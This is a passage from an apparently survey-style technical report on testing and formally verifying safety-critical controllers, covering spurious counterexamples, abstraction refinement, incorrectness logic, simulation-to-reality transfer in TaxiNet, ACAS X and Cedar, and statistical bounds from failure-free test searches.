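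This filter does not correct the model, which still allows such jumps. After rejecting a jump of 95 MW, the search may return one of 94.9 MW.

A replay also needs a simulator that gives the same result each time, and some don't. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies three systems whose results vary between runs. One is a robot tested in the Gazebo simulator, where the variation comes from the simulation and the software around it. Another is a robot arm, where the variation comes from the neural network that chooses the arm's movements.

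With such a system, one clean replay doesn't show that a failure was spurious. If a real failure appears in one replay out of five, a single replay will miss it 80% of the time, and ten replays will all miss it about 11% of the time.

### Refining the model after each spurious failure

Engineers can use spurious failures to correct the model instead of discarding them one by one. The standard automatic method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). They designed it for model checking, where there are often too many possible states to examine. Their tool groups states together to make a smaller, over-approximate model.

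They illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The specification requires the light to always turn red again eventually. Suppose the smaller model combines green and yellow into one state called "go". The real light can move from green to yellow, so the model must allow a step from "go" to "go". It therefore also allows the light to stay on "go" forever, and the model checker reports this as a violation.

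The tool then tries to follow the reported run in the detailed model. The first "go" can be green and the second yellow, but the third is impossible because the light must now turn red. The tool removes this false run by splitting "go" into green and yellow. It then checks the new model and repeats the process if another false run appears.

Every version of the model is an over-approximation, so a proof about any version also holds for the detailed system. For the specifications that the method fully supports, Clarke and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with either a real counterexample or a proof. The loop ends because the system has a finite number of states. A model with continuous quantities such as frequency may keep producing new spurious failures indefinitely.

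Clarke and colleagues also tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, circuits that each store one bit. Two existing versions of the model checker could not verify it. The new tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle design error.

The chip's designers had a complete description of the chip, so the tool could check every suspected failure against it. Nobody has such a description of a power grid, and using a detailed simulator instead can introduce a serious mistake. Suppose the simulator never produces a jump above 70 MW because its programmers left out one factory. It won't reproduce the failure at 95 MW, or one at 75 MW. If the engineers then lower the model's limit from 100 to 70 MW, the model no longer includes every jump that can happen on the real grid, so a proof in the model no longer shows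 that the grid is safe. They need independent evidence for the new limit, such as the maximum power that the grid's connections can physically carry.

The infrastructure planned for Safeguarded AI would also store counterexamples and feed them into later searches. Many of these would show that a proposed proof fails, not that the controller is unsafe. Ammann describes neural certificates, which are trained functions whose properties imply that a system is safe or stable. One kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns each state a number that must fall as the system settles. If the number rises somewhere, the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still handle that state safely. A tester would have to run the controller from that state to find out.

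### Proving that a bug is real

Logic can also prove that a failure is real. In 2020 Peter O'Hearn proposed incorrectness logic, a counterpart to Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for proving programs correct. The lectures in *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) compare the two.

Statements in both logics relate a program *c*, a set *P* of starting states and a set *Q* of final states. Hoare's {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that every final state the program can reach from *P* is in *Q*, so *Q* over-approximates the reachable states. O'Hearn's [*P*] *c* [*Q*] means that the program can reach every state in *Q* from some state in *P*, so *Q* under-approximates the reachable states.

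Suppose a program sets *y* to 42 if *x* is even and otherwise does nothing, and *y* starts at 0. O'Hearn's logic doesn't allow the result "*y* is 42", because that includes the state where *x* is 1 and *y* is 42, which the program can't reach. The result "*y* is 42 and *x* is even" is valid, and it would refute a claim that *y* always stays at 0.

A proof of correctness has to cover every path through the program, though it can leave out details along each one. Proving incorrectness takes only one path that leads to a bug, as long as the proof keeps the details of that path. An analysis can therefore run through a loop just three times and still prove that a bug exists.

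Meta, Amazon and Microsoft use a tool called Infer to catch bugs, but it was built on a logic for proving that bugs are absent. When Infer fails to find a proof, it uses rules of thumb to decide whether to report the failure as a bug. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that these rules have no clear formal basis.

Pulse-X, a similar tool built on incorrectness logic, found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed them. Developers had also fixed a higher share of the bugs that Pulse-X reported in a 2015 version of OpenSSL than of those that Infer reported in it.

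Pulse-X also separates errors that depend on how other code calls a function from errors that don't, and it normally reports only the second kind. For example, a function that writes to whatever memory address it receives will crash if it receives an empty one. Le and colleagues call this a latent error, since the rest of the program may never pass the function an empty address.

The battery's failure at 95 MW is similar to a latent error. It may be true that the frequency leaves its limits if demand jumps by 95 MW, even though no such jump can happen at present. The grid operator can learn from this that the controller has less than 15 MW to spare above the largest jump that can happen now. If a new data centre later raises that largest jump to 95 MW, the failure could actually happen.

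Language models have made false alarms a bigger problem for programmers. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, received so many false bug reports that it announced it would stop paying rewards for reports. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) proposes that a language model should have to attach a machine-checked proof to each bug it reports. The paper's logic, also called Mizzle, is for concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once.

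One example is a shared stack of items. Two threads each add an item and then take one off. If both read the stack before either has updated it, the second update erases the item the first one added, and one thread later finds the stack empty. On an eight-core computer, this error often took over a thousand runs to appear. A proof only has to describe the order of steps that causes the error, so it doesn't matter how rarely the error occurs.

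A language-model agent using Mizzle certified bugs that the researchers had planted, at an average cost of less than a dollar per bug. It also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in an existing library. The certificates depend on a model of the programming language OCaml that covers only part of the language. The model assumes all threads see changes to memory in the same order, so Mizzle can't certify bugs that arise when they don't. Pulse-X has a similar limitation, and its few false alarms came from code its model didn't cover.

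These logics require exact rules for what each instruction does. The battery's controller is a program, so a proof could show that a particular series of frequency readings makes it give the wrong command. No program logic can establish whether the grid can produce those readings, because that depends on physics.

Safeguarded AI might not need separate logics for proving safety and finding failures. *Outcome Logic* (2023) presents one logic for proving both correctness and incorrectness, and shows that any false specification written in it can also be disproved in it. At least for software, a verifier with this ability could return a certified failure when no proof of correctness exists.

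### What a test harness would still need

*Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how much a runnable model has to contain. Its simulations include the physical process, the controller, the sensors and actuators, the changing environment, and faults and recovery. In its case study, a controller runs a pump according to water and methane levels, and the simulator records both the true and the erroneous methane signals.

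A proof can treat sensor error as a range, for example by assuming that each frequency reading is within 0.01 Hz of the true value, but the test harness has to supply a specific reading each time. The table lists which parts of a proof model of the battery and its grid would carry over to the tests, and what engineers would have to add.

| Part | What carries over unchanged | What testing needs in addition |
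|---|---|---|
| Specification | Temporal-logic rules about quantities the harness can record | A program that calculates robustness values |
| Quantities and ranges | Names, units and limits, such as 100 MW for a load jump | Realistic patterns of change over time |
| Physical equations | Equations that a computer can solve step by step | A starting state, and a rule for choosing one next state where the model allows several |
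| Components | The promises that other components rely on | Working models of the components themselves |
| Uncertainty | Limits on probabilities | A specific distribution, if the tester wants failure rates |
| Running the policy | Nothing | Simulated sensors and actuators, a reset function and a record of random choices |
| Checking failures | Storage for counterexamples | A more detailed simulator for replays |

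Some specifications are harder to turn into tests. Ammann wants to be able to limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. To test this, the harness would have to run each situation twice with the same random events, once with the policy and once without it, and repeat the comparison many times to estimate the difference in probability.

The more detailed simulator may be the largest addition, because it is effectively a second world model. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that simulation, testing and monitoring often use different models with different assumptions, and that keeping them consistent is getting harder. For example, if the proof model and the simulator disagree about how fast the battery responds, testers may dismiss a real failure as spurious.

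The proof model can help catch such disagreements, because a model that can't generate a run may still be able to check one. Engineers could check simulated runs against the proof model, just as a monitor checks incoming data during operation. If the detailed simulator produced a load jump of 104 MW, the check would flag it as above the proof model's limit of 100 MW. The engineers would then have to find out whether the simulator was wrong or load jumps on the real grid could exceed that limit. If they could, the existing proof would not cover the real grid, even if the controller had passed every test.

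## What have such searches found, and do the failures occur in reality?

Researchers can test whether a simulated failure is real by staging the same situation with the real system. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such an experiment with a self-driving car running Apollo, an open-source driving system.

### From a simulated track to a real one

The researchers used a simulated copy of a test track and wrote a Scenic program in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and then walks on. VerifAI varied the pedestrian's timing. About 2% of the 1,294 simulations were unsafe.

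The researchers then chose seven of the simulated cases, some safe and some unsafe, and repeated them on the real track in a total of 23 runs. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

The percentages count runs, not cases, and the sample is tiny. If the eight runs in the first row were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% would be about 24% to 91%. Several runs repeated the same case, so the real uncertainty is larger.

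Even so, the simulations helped the team choose which cases to test on the track. Five of the eight runs chosen from the simulated failures were unsafe. If the team had chosen cases at random from the 1,294, only about one in fifty would have been unsafe even in simulation.

One of the 15 runs in the second row was unsafe. If those runs were typical of the roughly 98% of cases that looked safe in simulation, real failures among such cases would make up about 6.5% of all cases. The simulated failures would add 62.5% of the other 2%, or only 1.25%. About five out of six real failures would then come from situations that had looked safe in simulation. This estimate depends on a single unsafe run, and it would exaggerate the problem if the researchers picked some of their safe cases because they were close calls.

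One pedestrian scenario is enough to show that a failure found in simulation can happen with the real car, but not to estimate how often simulated failures happen in reality. A simulator that reproduces one slow-moving pedestrian well may be inaccurate for heavy rain, or for a lorry that changes lanes at speed.

### Tracing failures to their causes

Engineers can do more with a failure if they know what caused it. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for failures and their causes in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing supplied the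 system without describing its training images, so the researchers at Berkeley couldn't aim their tests at known gaps in those images.

In the main tests, the aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The specification required it to come within 1.5 metres of the line within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. A Scenic program set the starting position and angle, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion.

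Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the specification in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% of the runs the aircraft left the runway. These rates depend on the starting positions and weather the testers chose, so they don't predict how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport.

VerifAI had stored the settings and robustness value of every run, so the researchers could plot the scores against each setting. TaxiNet consistently did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. Using the airport map, the researchers traced this to a crossing with another runway, which hides the centreline and edge markings.

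TaxiNet did badly under clear skies between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which would be impossible at a real airport, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the specification, which showed that the errors came from the network, not the controller.

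The researchers then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size. The table compares the original with three retrained versions.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the settings | 83% | 0.6% |
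| Random scenes, with extra ones from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The researchers also gave the network that scored 82% further training with extra images of the crossing, and its score fell to 73%. The search had located the problem correctly, but training on more examples of it did not reliably fix it.

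The study involved no real aircraft. Shadows, dim light and crossing runways do occur at real airports, which makes TaxiNet's failures under these conditions more believable than failures that depend on altering a few pixels. But the X-Plane simulator has quirks. For example, it seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the researchers left light rain out of their tests.

### Comparing a product with a proved model

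Researchers had to run the car and TaxiNet to see them fail. They can sometimes skip this step by proving which behaviour is safe and then looking for where a product behaves differently. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, for a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners.

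ACAS X gives pilots advice such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It chooses the advice from a table of scores, which its developers calculated by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The table is too large to verify each entry directly.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore started from the advice. For each kind of advice, they worked out a safe region: the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. In a near collision, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers every way of following the advice, including climbing faster than the minimum.

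The safe regions are formulas, so checking a table entry takes only arithmetic, not simulated flight. The researchers checked 648.6 billion points at which the table stores scores. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice wasn't provably safe there but some other advice was. For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points.

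*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer account of the work, gives a good example. Two aircraft are flying towards each other, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, while the other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If nothing changes, the pilot's aircraft will gain 660 feet and the other will lose 500, so they will pass 560 feet apart vertically.

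But ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. If the pilot starts levelling off at once, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet. The other aircraft comes down to 100 feet above the pilot's original height, so they pass about 30 feet apart. The advice would turn a safe encounter into a near collision unless ACAS X corrects it in time.

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues traced a similar case to the table's inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, and improvements to that part of the system were under way when they published. Simulation can also find such problems, and the developers had independently used it to discover the behaviour in the 2016 example.

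Many of the counterexamples were false alarms. The original proof assumed that the pilot follows the same advice forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. When the researchers tested many of the counterexamples on the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with later advice. The researchers then proved new regions that allow for a later correction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft can accelerate. The researchers refined their model by hand, whereas Clarke and colleagues' tool for chip designs does so automatically after a false alarm.

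The 2016 comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the table's points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. They also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) dropped the straight-line assumption by treating the intruder as a player that makes its own decisions.

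The same safe regions could also be used for proof gating. One design that Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers would check each piece of advice during flight and replace it if it fell outside its safe region.

### One model for proofs and tests

Amazon has used a single formal model for both proofs and tests of Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what in an application. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the developers wrote the core of the system twice. The production code is in Rust, a mainstream programming language, and the model is in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. The model has about 1,700 lines for components that take about 11,600 lines in Rust.

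The developers proved properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. They then generated millions of random inputs and checked that the production code gave the same outputs as the model. Some parts of the production code, such as the program that reads the rules, had no counterpart in the model, so the developers tested them against general properties instead. For example, writing a rule out as text and reading it back should produce the same rule.

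| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proving properties of it | 4 | The validator, which checks rules for errors in advance, could run forever. |
| Comparing the production code with the model | 10 | The production code accepted internet addresses written with base-8 numbers. |
| Testing properties of the production code directly | 11 | The program that tidies the layout of rules deleted some comments. |

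Testing therefore found 21 bugs and the proofs found four, but the proofs covered only the short Lean model, while the tests also covered thousands of lines of production code that nobody had modelled. A team without a Lean model could have found the 11 bugs in the last row.

Comparing two versions also doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the developers dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

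If a program generates random rules, data and requests independently, most of the rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error-handling code. The developers therefore generated a description of the data first and then generated the rest to fit it. Even then, about 35% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". Another generator cut this to about 10%.

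Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. One was the validator's endless loop, which the developers found while trying to prove that the validator always finishes. Random inputs had almost no chance of triggering it. Other missed bugs involved badly formed rules, which the generators never produced.

Language models may make such proofs much easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow that analyses a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. In trials on three existing codebases, it proved more than 1,200 theorems, all checked by computer, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

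The number of theorems is weak evidence of safety, because a system that writes its own specifications can prove many facts that don't matter. The autopilot bugs are more impressive, but to tell whether one could cause a crash, engineers still need to know whether the conditions that trigger it can arise in flight.

### Recent measurements of transfer

Cedar's tests ran the production code itself, so they needed no model of the physical world. Tests of vehicles and robots usually need a simulator, which may produce spurious failures or hide real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the hiding of real failures "false confidence".

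Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, and recall is the share of real failures that also happen in simulation.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) measured both what a search found and whether the failures occurred in reality for the LeoRover, a small robot that a neural network steers using camera images. They searched for patches of visual noise that would make the robot steer wrongly. They calculated which parts of the image most influenced the steering and placed more of the noise there, which raised the search's median success rate from about 54% to 70%.

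They then tried a selection of the patches on the physical robot. Simulation predicted the physical failures with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.67, missing 28 of them. These figures imply that about 57 failures happened both in simulation and in reality, and about three only in simulation. The physical robot therefore failed about 85 times and the simulated one about 60 times, so simulation underestimated how often the robot would fail on these patches.

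In the 2020 track experiment, precision was 0.63 and recall was 0.83 (five of the six unsafe track runs came from simulated failures). The higher precision in 2026 doesn't show that simulators have improved, because the machines and tests were different and a patch of noise is easier to reproduce exactly than a pedestrian's hesitation. The recall figures are even harder to compare, because they depend on which cases each team chose to repeat in reality.

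*RoboBuilder* (2026) gives further examples of false confidence. AI agents designed robots to cross a course, and some designs that succeeded in simulation stopped short of the goal on the real course. Among the 48 designs that crossed both courses, simulated and real crossing times had a rank correlation of 0.78, so the simulator predicted fairly well which of these robots would be faster. Because this correlation excludes the designs that failed, it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicted failure.

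The agents could also learn from the real failures. One round of redesign based on the real runs replaced most of the failed designs with ones that crossed.

Some people who work with industrial robots have more confidence in simulation. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), researchers showed practitioners failures that the test generator Surrealist had found in simulated navigation. Half the participants were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half were only marginally concerned. The participants found the failures realistic and similar to ones they had seen on real robots.

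One participant said they had never seen a failure that Surrealist hadn't also produced. If that were generally true, recall would be close to 1. But this is one person's memory, whereas Sohail and colleagues ran physical tests and counted the missed failures. The practitioners also criticised the simulations for weaknesses such as unrealistic sensor noise and overly simple obstacle shapes, and one would still retest on a real robot.

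Driving researchers have worked more on making simulations realistic than on measuring whether the results carry over to real roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, and 76% of the studies tried to reduce that gap. Many worked on making traffic or camera images more realistic, but better images don't show that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measurement from a list that included sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements don't show which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result.

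### What the successful searches had in common

All the searches dealt with narrow tasks. The pedestrian scenario varied only the timing of one person's movements, TaxiNet's tests varied six settings, and the ACAS X table describes an encounter using seven quantities. Cedar's inputs are more varied, but they follow the rules of a small formal language. In each case, the testers could list what might change and generate examples.

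The specifications were also clear enough for a computer to check without human judgement. TaxiNet had to stay within 1.5 metres of a line, ACAS X had to keep two aircraft a fixed distance apart, and Cedar's production code had to agree with the model.

Researchers collected a lot of evidence only where tests were easy to repeat. The 4,000 TaxiNet runs add up to about 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Cedar's production code takes a median of 10 microseconds to answer a test request, and Amazon runs each kind of test for six hours a day. With a real car, researchers completed only 23 runs.

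By these standards, the battery controller is a good candidate for such a search and a general AI agent is a poor one.

Only the ACAS X and Cedar studies used models written for proofs, and both models were small. The ACAS X model describes two aircraft under simple assumptions about how they fly, and the Cedar model is a short program. The tests of the car, TaxiNet and the LeoRover found failures in ordinary simulators, without a formally verified world model.

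## What does a search that finds nothing establish?

The searches of the self-driving car, TaxiNet and ACAS X all found failures, which engineers could replay and examine. If a search of the battery controller finds none, how much the tester learns depends on how the search chose its runs.

### Random runs

Random sampling is the easiest method to interpret. Let *r* be the controller's failure rate, the probability that it fails in a situation the tester draws at random. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A controller with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass every run, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%.

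Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for averages of any quantity with known upper and lower limits. Because it is so general, it is much looser here, giving about 1.4% for the same 10,000 runs.

Cutting the risk of a lucky clean result from one in 20 to one in a billion only raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 21/*n*. Showing that failures are very rare takes far more runs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. They added random noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, while a simple driver model from the research literature crashed in 40% of its runs.

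By the 3/*n* rule, the truck's collision rate in this scenario was below 0.15%. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million collision-free runs, or about four and a half years at the same speed.

The bound also holds only for the tester's model and distribution. Warner and colleagues, for example, used the amount of noise that a sensor requirement would permit rather than measuring the noise of real sensors. They reasoned that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

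Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is higher, at three failures per million miles, and a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of a clean record. They add that their conclusion might no longer hold if people started to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars.

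### Correcting for a directed search

Warner and colleagues also ran two directed searches on the truck. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method, which trains a generative model to produce noise that is both dangerous and plausible, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Neither figure measures how often the truck would crash, because both methods choose the noise to cause crashes.

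The 3/*n* rule is just as misleading when a directed search finds nothing. Suppose the battery controller fails whenever the outage comes in the first second of the run, which happens in 1% of situations. Random sampling would almost certainly find this failure within 1,500 runs. A directed search that got its first low scores from later outages might spend all 1,500 runs on later outages. The rule would then give a bound of 0.2%, a fifth of the true failure rate.

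Importance sampling corrects for the steering. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in the world model, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the steered search draws it. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the controller fails in *x* and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*) over all situations, and multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

*r* = Σ *p*(*x*) *F*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *F*(*x*)

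The right-hand side averages over steered runs, counting each failure as its weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each pass as zero. If the search draws a situation 100 times as often as it would naturally occur, a failure there counts as 1/100.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 steered runs fail and each failure has a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 110 million runs to be as precise.

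The tester must be able to calculate *q*(*x*) for every run. The cross-entropy method makes this easy because it draws from an explicit distribution. A language model that proposes full throttle and no braking may find a failure at once, but it doesn't supply a usable probability, so the tester can't use that failure to estimate the failure rate.

### Missing a whole type of failure

Importance sampling also requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero wherever a failure is possible, but formally meeting this condition isn't enough. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* with an example that translates easily to the battery.

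Suppose sudden changes in demand follow a bell curve, and the controller fails if demand rises by at least four standard deviations or falls by at least three. The true failure rate is about 0.14%, nearly all of it from falls. A search that first finds failures caused by rises may centre its sampling on a rise of four standard deviations. Its estimate will then settle at about 0.003%, which is about 44 times too low.

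The steered distribution can produce large falls, but only about once in 780 billion runs, so no tester will ever see one. Such a run would have a weight of almost 500 million, which would make the estimate correct when averaged over enough runs.

Corso and colleagues say testers can recognise a badly chosen distribution by its large weights. This check doesn't work here because every failure the tester sees has a tiny weight. Arief and colleagues prove that the measured error is likely to look acceptable even though the estimate is far too low.

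More cautious sampling helps a search avoid missing failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions. An existing method, which used thin-tailed distributions that rarely produce extreme values, missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's method uses heavier tails, so it keeps sampling far from the failures it has already found.

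A simpler precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs at random from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10. In the example with rises and falls, 10,000 runs drawn this way would have about a 74% chance of including a large fall, and a single large fall would raise the estimate to about 0.1%. If the 1,000 random runs are all clean, they also give a bound of 0.3%, however badly the steering worked.

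Arief and colleagues go further and aim for an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure and possibly some safe situations, much like an over-approximate model. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of landing inside the boundary. The guarantee that no failure lies outside it holds only if every situation more extreme than a failing one also causes a failure. This may be true of the size of an outage and the delay in the readings, but it isn't true of an outage's timing if the controller fails for early and late outages but not for those in between.

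### How likely was the search to find a flaw?

Most directed searches don't produce weights, but finding nothing can still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the search's power, which is the chance that it would have found a flaw if one existed.

If 300 of 1,000 controllers have a serious flaw, a search with 80% power catches 240 of them. The other 60 pass, along with the 700 sound controllers, so about 8% of those that pass are flawed. If the search has only 20% power, 240 flawed controllers pass, and the share is about 26%, barely below the original 30%.

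In general, if *f* is the probability of a flaw before the search and *d* is the power, the probability after a clean search is *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *f*]. A second clean search with 80% power would reduce the probability from 8% to under 2%, but only if the two searches miss different flaws. If both miss the same fifth of flaws, the probability stays at 8%.

The tester also has to say what counts as a flaw, including how often it must occur. Ten thousand random runs have a 63% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 situations, but only a 1% chance of catching one that happens once in a million.

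The starting figure of 30% is harder to justify. The search with 80% power would leave about 1% if the starting figure were 5%, and 32% if it were 70%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same point about failure rates. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits those beliefs.

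*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If 300 random runs then produce no failures, the assessor can be at least 98% confident that the rate is below one in 100. But no number of failure-free runs would guarantee more than 80% confidence that it is below one in 1,000, because the initial belief allows the true rate to be just above or just below that limit, and testing can't distinguish the two cases. To guarantee more, the assessor needs a stronger initial belief, such as some confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

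### Measuring power with planted faults

Testers can measure a search's power by planting faults. They might make 50 copies of the battery controller, put a different fault in each, and run the search on all of them. If it finds 40 of the faults, its estimated power is 80%. With only 50 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. If a controller had a 30% chance of a flaw before the search, finding nothing would therefore lower that chance to between 4% and 13%.

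This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Reversing a sign in the code may create a fault that shows up in every run, while a real flaw may require a rare combination of events. Faults from earlier versions of the same controller are more realistic. Corso and colleagues describe a similar technique that uses weaker versions of a learned system, which fail more often but in related ways, to find where the final version is likely to fail.

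The planted faults also have to be varied. The language model broke the car's speed limit at once but rarely found the magnet controller's failure, so a tester who planted only one of these faults would overrate or underrate it. Running several tools doesn't guarantee high power, since every 2026 competition entrant missed the steam condenser's failure.

### Estimating what the search has not reached

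Someone has to invent planted faults, but Good–Turing estimation uses only the search's own records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking German naval codes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* illustrates it with a simulation in which each message uses a three-letter key from a code book. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once. Dividing 802 by 2,000 gave an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message would use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

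The estimate works because the number of keys seen only once is a good indication of how many have not been seen. If many keys have appeared only once, many others that are about as rare have probably not appeared yet. Once nearly every key has appeared several times, few unseen keys are likely to remain.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the idea to fuzzing by comparing a tester to an ecologist counting species in a forest, where each path through the program is a species. If a tester runs 10,000 random inputs and sees five paths exactly once each, the next input has about a 0.05% chance of taking a new path. On this view, a bug that no test has triggered must lie on a new path, so the chance that the next input finds one is at most about 0.05%.

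That last step doesn't always hold for the battery. A controller might give the wrong command when it processes an unusually large number, even on a familiar path through its code. If the controller is a neural network, it may carry out the same operations in every run, so testers would learn almost nothing from counting paths. They would need to classify runs by what happened on the grid, such as which protective switches opened.

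Some programs cause a different problem because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test reaches about a thousand new pieces. Dividing the number of pieces reached only once by the number of tests gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. They instead count the tests that reached a piece no other test reached, which is three of the hundred, so the estimate is 3%.

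For four programs, the original method's estimates were between about 120 and 3,600 times the actual chance of triggering a bug, and the new method's were between about 40 and 350 times. These overestimates would lead testers to continue for longer than necessary, but not to stop too early.

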